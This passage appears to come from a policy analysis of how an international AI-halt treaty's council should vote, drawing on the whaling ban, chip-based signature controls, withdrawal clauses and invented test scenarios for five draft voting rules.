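Requiring a larger majority, short of unanimity, does not solve the compliance problem. Raising the requirement on the fifteen-seat council from eight votes to ten or twelve makes states lose less often, but a state that does lose has just as much to gain by refusing. Maggi and Morelli also find that an organisation may do best with majority voting on routine matters and unanimity on high-stakes ones. The EU fits this pattern. Because a halt would be a high-stakes matter, the finding counts against deciding on one by majority vote.

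### A state that believes its lead is decisive

A leading developer state might fail this test because it could lose far more from a halt than from an ordinary lost vote. If complying meant a loss of 20 instead of 4, even a government with δ at 0.9 would refuse.

Majority rule can also fail because an outvoted government thinks it might stop needing the other members. Suppose a government with δ at 0.9 believes that each decision brings a one-in-eight chance that its AI lead will make their cooperation worthless. Future cooperation is then worth 3.7 to it instead of 9, so it refuses to comply even when complying would reduce its payoff by only 4.

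Fear of a catastrophe makes states more likely to comply. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two rival blocs that value winning the AI race at about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. They calculate that if the first to break an agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement. But a government that considers its lead decisive would put its chance of winning much higher than 75%, and might also value winning more than the model assumes.

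Maggi and Morelli's model assumes that all members start out equal. They suspect, but do not prove, that if some members had less to lose from a break-up, the best rule would sometimes give those members a veto. Caro-Burnett later modelled unequal members in *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* and found that the best arrangement often gives votes to only some of them.

This is a serious argument for a veto, but the basic model may overstate the damage from refusal. It assumes that one refusal makes the decision worthless, but other states could still cite a finding that the accused state ignored to justify export controls. On the other hand, the model assumes that a state that refuses loses the benefits of cooperation. If everyone else halted training, the state that kept going would still benefit from the lower risk from their systems. The treaty would need something else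 to withhold from it, such as chips or trade.

### The whaling ban

The closest precedent is the ban on commercial whaling, which members voted for over the objection of the leading whaling states. The *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946) requires a simple majority for most decisions of the International Whaling Commission, but three-quarters of the votes cast to change the binding catch limits. Lifting the ban also takes three-quarters.

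On 23 July 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. Reuters (1982) identified Japan and the Soviet Union as the two leading whaling nations. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* records that both voted no, along with five other whaling states. Days before the vote, Japan had warned that a ban would break up the commission, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Whaling authority pushes a touchy ban on hunting* (1982).

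Under the convention, any member, including one that was outvoted, can object to a new limit within 90 days of the official notice. The limit then does not apply to that state unless it withdraws its objection. One objection gives the other members at least 90 more days to object. The commission sent its notice on 6 August 1982 (International Whaling Commission, *Amendments to the Schedule*, 1982), and four of the seven opponents then objected. The dates of their objections below come from the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018).

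| State that voted no | Objection | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Withdrew it in stages in 1987 and 1988 | Whaled under research permits, then left in 2019 |
| Norway | Still stands | Resumed commercial whaling in 1993 |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | Still stands | No longer whales commercially |
| Peru | Withdrew it in July 1983 | Accepted the ban |
| Iceland | None | Left in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the ban and resumed commercial whaling in 2006 |
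| Brazil and South Korea | None | Accepted the ban |

Japan gave up its objection after what IWMC, a pro-whaling group, calls political deals with the United States, which had threatened to cut Japan's access to fish in American waters. But the convention lets any government issue its own permits to kill whales for research. Japan used these permits to kill hundreds of whales a year and sold the meat.

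Norway relied on its objection. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1998-1* (1998) complained that Norway had again raised its quota despite three earlier calls to stop. Yet the commission's summary of its *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001) described Norway as exercising a right. Norway now kills more than 500 minke whales a year, according to the EIA, a campaign group.

Catches still fell substantially. The EIA (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales that Japan, Norway and Iceland killed between 1986 and August 2024, or about 1,100 a year. The worldwide limit for 1982 was just under 14,100, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commission compromises to protect sperm whale*, though the actual catch may have differed. Whaling would probably have declined anyway as whales became scarce and demand for the meat fell, so the ban does not account for the whole difference.

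In September 2018, members of the International Whaling Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to end the ban on commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27, according to the Earth Island Institute, a conservation group. On 26 December, Japan announced that it would leave. The convention allows a state to leave only on 30 June, if it gives notice by 1 January. In July 2019, Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters but stopped hunting in the Southern Ocean.

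The ban has outlasted Japan's membership in the commission. In October 2026, on the last day of its meeting, the commission dropped a resolution to reopen commercial whaling (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). Iceland's government plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 to end commercial whaling there (Williams 2026, *Iceland towards ban on whaling*).

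The whaling case supports majority voting because consensus would have produced no ban, and most of the states that lost the vote eventually stopped whaling. Some stopped because of pressure from outside the commission, but the vote gave the United States a common rule to press for. The case also counts against majority voting, because the most determined states kept whaling by objecting to the ban, using permits or leaving the commission.

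Exemptions matter more for AI than for whaling, because a partial whaling ban still saves whales, but a partial AI halt could leave the most dangerous developer at work. An objection clause would let a leading developer state exempt itself after losing the vote, which would in effect give it a veto over any halt on its own territory. But without such a clause, Japan and Norway might have left the International Whaling Commission in 1982.

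### Chips that check for signatures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that controls what the chip can run. This would make it physically harder for an outvoted state to refuse to comply. The processor's rules might block training runs above a certain size, and it would accept new rules only with valid cryptographic signatures. Each government would create its signature with its own secret key, and the processor could check it.

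The treaty's voting threshold could then be built into the chips. Suppose the fifteen-seat council needs ten votes for a finding, and the chips accept new rules only with signatures from ten of the fifteen governments. If ten governments vote yes and sign rules that block frontier training, those rules apply to chips in all fifteen countries. The five outvoted governments cannot exempt their own companies with only five signatures. An outvoted state could still build chips without the controls, but that would take time, and the others could respond.

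An outvoted state could also decline to install the new rules. To prevent this, each set of rules would expire, for example after three months, and a chip without an update would stop working. A halt might therefore take up to three months to reach an unwilling state. A one-month lifetime would better match the 30-day periods in the draft treaties.

The voters would also have to translate a finding into something a processor can check, such as the size of a training run, because a processor cannot determine whether a system has reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Members could write and test the halt rules when they join, leaving only the signatures for later.

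The signature requirement also lets states block stricter rules. If every state must sign, any one of them can block a rule by refusing. Aarne and Petrie point out that the government most willing to take risks would then set the limit for everyone. If ten of fifteen signatures are enough, six governments can block. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block alone, since a majority could otherwise write rules that slow one country's chips.

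When rules expire, refusing to sign new ones can leave no rules in force instead of preserving the current ones. The table covers a case in which new rules need ten signatures and six governments refuse to sign stricter ones.

| What the treaty provides when the current rules expire | Result |
|---|---|
| Chips lock | All work on them stops |
| Eight governments can extend the current rules | Training continues if eight sign |
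| Chips switch to a fallback ruleset | Frontier training stops, but small-scale and approved work continues |

Locking every chip would let six governments threaten hospitals and businesses everywhere to win concessions. Extensions of the old rules remove that threat, but they should require a majority. If one signature were enough, an outvoted state could secretly extend them for its own data centres after ten others had signed a halt.

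A *fallback ruleset* is a restrictive set of rules already stored in the chip. It might allow any computation on a small cluster and the use of models that members have approved as safe. Like the snapback, it makes a halt the result of deadlock, so opponents can't prevent a halt by refusing to sign. But it would also let six governments force a halt by refusing to renew the ordinary rules. Aarne and Petrie think that major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and that early versions of the chips might not support a fallback.

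They also think an agreement that relies only on verification would probably be more stable than one with locked rules. If one state escaped the controls, the others could abandon a verification-only agreement at once, whereas locked chips would hold them back while the cheater pulled ahead.

### Leaving the treaty

An outvoted state can also leave, as Japan left the League and the whaling commission. Finke recommends letting members of an AI agreement withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The main case is that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up.

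A four-month notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a set of 86 international agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the Paris climate agreement a year and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years.

A withdrawal notice period designed for outside threats works less well after a lost vote. If a government could call a finding against its own developer an extraordinary event, it could withdraw and resume training after four months. The treaty could rule this out and require a longer notice period, perhaps a year, from any state under a halt. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons similarly keeps a withdrawing state bound while it is involved in an armed conflict. A government that thought its lead was decisive might still ignore the notice period, but it would be openly breaking the treaty, which would give the other states grounds to act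 immediately.

One departure can also lead to others. When a state gives notice under the whaling convention, any other member has a month to give its own notice and leave on the same day. A similar clause in an AI treaty would reassure China and the United States that neither would stay bound after the other left, but one country's notice could then end the halt in both.

With jointly signed chips, the treaty must also settle what happens to a departing state's key. If chips still required that state's signature, it could block new rules after leaving. Its own chips would still need signatures from the remaining members, who could let the rules on those chips expire. That would make leaving much more damaging for a state, and might make a leading developer state unwilling to join.

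## Testing five voting rules on the same three situations

The exact wording of a voting clause affects how often a leading developer state would lose a vote, and so have a reason to leave. The comparison below applies five complete clauses to the same three situations. The situations and votes are invented, but two recent UN votes on AI suggest how governments might divide.

### Five draft clauses

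Under every clause, a case begins when a panel of nine independent testers sends its report to the fifteen-seat council. A finding that the threshold has been crossed halts frontier training by the developer it names, and training continues until such a finding is made. The quorum is ten, and days count from when the council receives the report.

| Rule | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Consensus | The council adopts a finding if no member present formally objects. If it has not adopted one by the end of day 14, there is no finding and training continues. |
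| Two-thirds | A finding needs the votes of ten members. If it has not received them by the end of day 14, there is no finding and training continues. |
| Weighted votes | A finding needs the support of members that hold 85% of all votes. If it has not received this by the end of day 14, there is no finding and training continues. |
| Majority with vetoes | A finding needs the votes of eight members and fails if the United States or China votes against it. If the council has not adopted one by the end of day 14, training continues. |
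| Reverse consensus | If the testers report that a system has reached the trigger, the finding takes effect at the end of day 14 without a vote. The council can prevent this only if every member present at an earlier meeting agrees to reject the report. |

The timetable comes partly from the draft treaty that proposed the council, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It gives a state five days to clarify a concern about its compliance, so the council here first meets on day 7. The draft also allows 24 hours for seeking consensus, which puts the first vote on day 8. Supporters of a finding can try again until day 14.

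The WTO's timetable would be too slow, because members cannot consider a panel report until 20 days after they receive it. The WTO also requires members with objections to circulate their reasons in writing at least 10 days before the meeting. That requirement would be worth copying with a shorter deadline.

The veto clause requires an ordinary majority and gives a veto to the two governments that hold one in Scher and colleagues' draft. It is slightly less strict than the draft, which requires both governments to agree, because here either government can abstain without blocking the finding.

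For the weighted clause, we assume that the United States has 20 votes, China has 15 and the other thirteen members have 5 each, for a total of 100. As with the real voting shares in the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017), the United States alone can block a decision that requires 85% of the votes, but China alone cannot.

### Three invented situations

In the *American case*, strong tests show that a developer in the United States has crossed the trigger, and the US government disputes them.

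In the *twin crossing*, testers report within the same month that an American system and a Chinese system have crossed the threshold. The council votes on each finding separately. This could plausibly happen. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind. AISI, the British test institute, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests and by less in later ones. It warns that these figures may not hold for the most recent jumps in hacking ability.

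In the *mixed-evidence case*, tests of a Chinese system give conflicting results, and the United States presses for a finding that would slow a competitor. The testers split five to four in favour of reporting a crossing. Real results can be as ambiguous. On Irregular's suite of real hacking targets, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but on none in the top "Elite" class. One delegation could cite the score on hard challenges, which had more than doubled since the previous model, while another could cite the failure on every Elite challenge. The British institute's later tests of the same model were much clearer, so a threshold may have been crossed even when a report is mixed.

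For a realistic mix of members, suppose the ten elected seats go to the states that will hold them on the UN Security Council in 2027. Africanews' *Five countries elected non-permanent members of UN Security Council* (2026) lists Zimbabwe, Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, and Trinidad and Tobago. The other five are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia.

| Bloc | Seats | American case | Twin crossing, each finding | Mixed evidence |
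|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| China | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Britain and France | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Austria, Latvia and Portugal | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The other seven | 7 | 4 yes, 3 abstain | 4 yes, 3 abstain | 2 yes, 2 no, 3 abstain |
| For–against–abstained | 15 | 11–1–3 | 9–3–3 | 8–4–3 |

The American case assumes that European allies would not vote with the United States. This happened in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States called the panel a "significant overreach", and only Paraguay voted with it. The Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour,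 as did Russia and China.

But allies sometimes side with Washington. In November a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. This time the European Union objected too, and Japan and Norway voted against the draft (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Neither vote would have stopped a company from training a model, so both are weak guides to how governments would vote on a halt.

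In the twin crossing, the United States and China protect each other, as France and Germany did in 2003, and Russia supports China. In each case, the three abstaining states depend on American or Chinese technology and do not want to offend either supplier.

### The results

| Rule | American case | Twin crossing | Mixed evidence | Smallest blocking coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No finding, day 14 | No findings, day 14 | No finding, day 14 | 1 (any member) |
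| Two-thirds | Finding, day 8 | No findings, day 14 | No finding, day 14 | 6 |
| Weighted votes | No finding, day 14 (65 votes of the 85 needed) | No findings, day 14 (45 votes) | No finding, day 14 (55 votes) | 1 (the United States) |
| Majority with vetoes | No finding, day 14 | No findings, day 14 | No finding, day 14 | 1 (the United States or China) |
| Reverse consensus | Finding, day 14 | Two findings, day 14 | Finding, day 14 | 15 |

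Consensus, weighted votes and vetoes produce the same result in all three situations, despite their very different procedures. Negotiators' choice among them would not change what happens to an American developer whose government objects.

Under the two-thirds rule, the council acts when one system is dangerous but not when two are. With two, each finding falls one vote short, because China votes yes when only an American developer is at risk but no when its own is at risk too. But the pact between the two countries is fragile. If the United States broke its promise and voted for the finding on the Chinese system, that finding would pass with ten votes and only the Chinese developer would have to stop. The pact would be harder to keep if the council decided the second case only after closing the first, because the state in the first case would already be safe and could break its promise.

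Reverse consensus takes six days longer than the two-thirds rule in the American case, because the finding takes effect only at the deadline. Under the two-thirds rule, ten willing members can vote as soon as they have heard the accused state. A drafter could combine the two rules by letting ten votes bring the finding into force early. Even the faster result comes 26 days after testing ends if the testers take as long to write their report as the British institute did in November.

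In the mixed-evidence case, reverse consensus produces a finding that only eight of fifteen governments support. The testers' vote decided the outcome. If one of the five testers in the majority had changed sides, the council would have had no report of a crossing to reject. If the clause had required six of the nine testers to agree, the same evidence would have led to no finding. So under reverse consensus, the majority required among the testers deserves as much attention as the council's voting rule.

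The veto clause is also harsher on countries without a veto. The mixed-evidence finding reached the required eight votes and failed only because China voted against it. Eight votes would be enough to halt a developer in a country without a veto, two fewer than under the two-thirds rule.

### The American case without the American vote

Suppose the treaty excludes the accused state and reduces the required votes in proportion. The other fourteen members vote as before.

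| Rule | Needed | Support | Result | Smallest blocking coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | 11 in favour, 3 abstain | Finding, day 7 | 1 (any remaining member) |
| Two-thirds | 10 of 14 members | 11 | Finding, day 8 | 5 |
| Weighted votes | 68 of 80 votes | 65 | No finding, day 14 | 1 (China) |
| Majority with vetoes | 8 of 14 members | 11 | Finding, day 8 | 1 (China) |
| Reverse consensus | At least one member against rejection | 11 in favour of the finding | Finding, day 14 | 14 |

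Exclusion allows the finding to pass under consensus and under the veto clause. Consensus becomes the fastest rule, because the three doubtful governments abstain and nobody else objects. But the United States would need only one ally to object on its behalf to block the finding, and it had one in February, when almost every other government voted the other way.

The finding still falls three votes short under the weighted clause. Any one of the abstaining states could have carried it with its 5 votes. China has gained a veto, since the other states hold only 65 of the remaining 80 votes. The veto does no harm in this case because China wants the finding, but China could use it to block the finding if it were protecting the United States.

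### The twin crossing with six members absent

If the United States, China, Russia and the three abstaining states stay away from both crossing votes, the nine supporters are one short of a quorum and cannot hold a valid meeting. The four rules that need a vote or a consensus still produce no findings.

Under reverse consensus, both findings still take effect on day 14, because the clause does not require a meeting to adopt them. The WTO's reverse consensus clause has members adopt a report "at a DSB meeting" (a meeting of its Dispute Settlement Body) and requires them to hold one if none is scheduled. On a fifteen-member council with a quorum of ten, the same wording would let six members stop a finding by staying away, even though rejecting it with everyone present would take all fifteen.

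The quorum also protects the absent states. Without it, the nine supporters could adopt both findings by consensus, because nobody present would object. They could also adopt them under the veto clause, because they have more than eight votes and an absent state cannot vote against. The United States and China would then have to attend to protect themselves. In 1950, the Soviet Union could not veto the UN Security Council's resolutions on the invasion of South Korea because it was boycotting the meetings.

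### Which results depend on the assumed votes

Much of the comparison holds whatever most members think. If the accused state votes no and each of the other fourteen members votes yes or no, there are 16,384 possible combinations of votes.

| Rule | Ways that produce a finding on an American system | Ways that produce a finding on a Chinese system |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0 | 0 |
| Two-thirds | 1,471 (9%) | 1,471 (9%) |
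| Weighted votes | 0 | 1 |
| Majority with vetoes | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse consensus | 16,383 | 16,383 |

These counts show where persuasion could change the outcome, but like the power indices, they are not probabilities. Under consensus or the veto clause, the accused state can block a finding however strong the evidence is. Under the weighted clause, the United States can always block a halt to an American developer, but China cannot block a halt to a Chinese one if all fourteen other members support it. This difference depends on the assumed weights, and one more vote would let China block the halt too.

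Under reverse consensus, a report that the trigger has been reached is almost certain to become a finding. Whether such a report exists depends on the testers, so the result in the mixed-evidence case depends on their assumed five-to-four split.

The results under the two-thirds rule depend more on the assumed votes than the results under the other rules do. In the American case, the finding passes with one vote to spare, so it would fail if Britain and France abstained out of loyalty to an ally. The twin findings would pass if one of the three abstaining states changed its mind. In the mixed-evidence case, two states would have to change their minds for the finding to pass. This sensitivity is partly an advantage because better evidence can change the outcome, but a threat or a side payment can change it too.

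The treatment of abstentions matters just as much. If the clause required two-thirds of the votes cast, the twin findings would pass with nine votes out of twelve, and the mixed-evidence finding would pass with eight, exactly two-thirds. The council would then have made a finding in all three situations without any government changing its vote.

### A checklist for any draft clause

A reader can apply most of these checks with a pencil and a list of members.

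1. Find out what happens at the end of the last day if the council has not voted. If the clause has no deadline, assume that opponents will delay for as long as it suits them.
2. Count the votes with the accused state against the finding, then with both leading developer states against it. If the finding cannot pass even when everyone else agrees, someone has a veto, whether or not the treaty mentions one.
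3. Remove each likely accused state in turn and count again. With weighted votes, check whether another state gains a veto.
4. Check whether the required majority is a share of all members or of the votes cast, and try the count with three abstentions.
5. Compare the quorum with the number of votes needed, and look for any step that has to take place at a meeting.
6. Find out who writes the report, how many of them must agree, and who appoints them if the members cannot.
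7. Add up the days from the end of testing to the latest possible decision, and check whether training continues in the meantime.
8. Count the votes needed to lift a mistaken halt, and check whether one state could keep it in place.
9. Change two votes in each count. If the result changes, find out what those two governments depend on and who supplies it.
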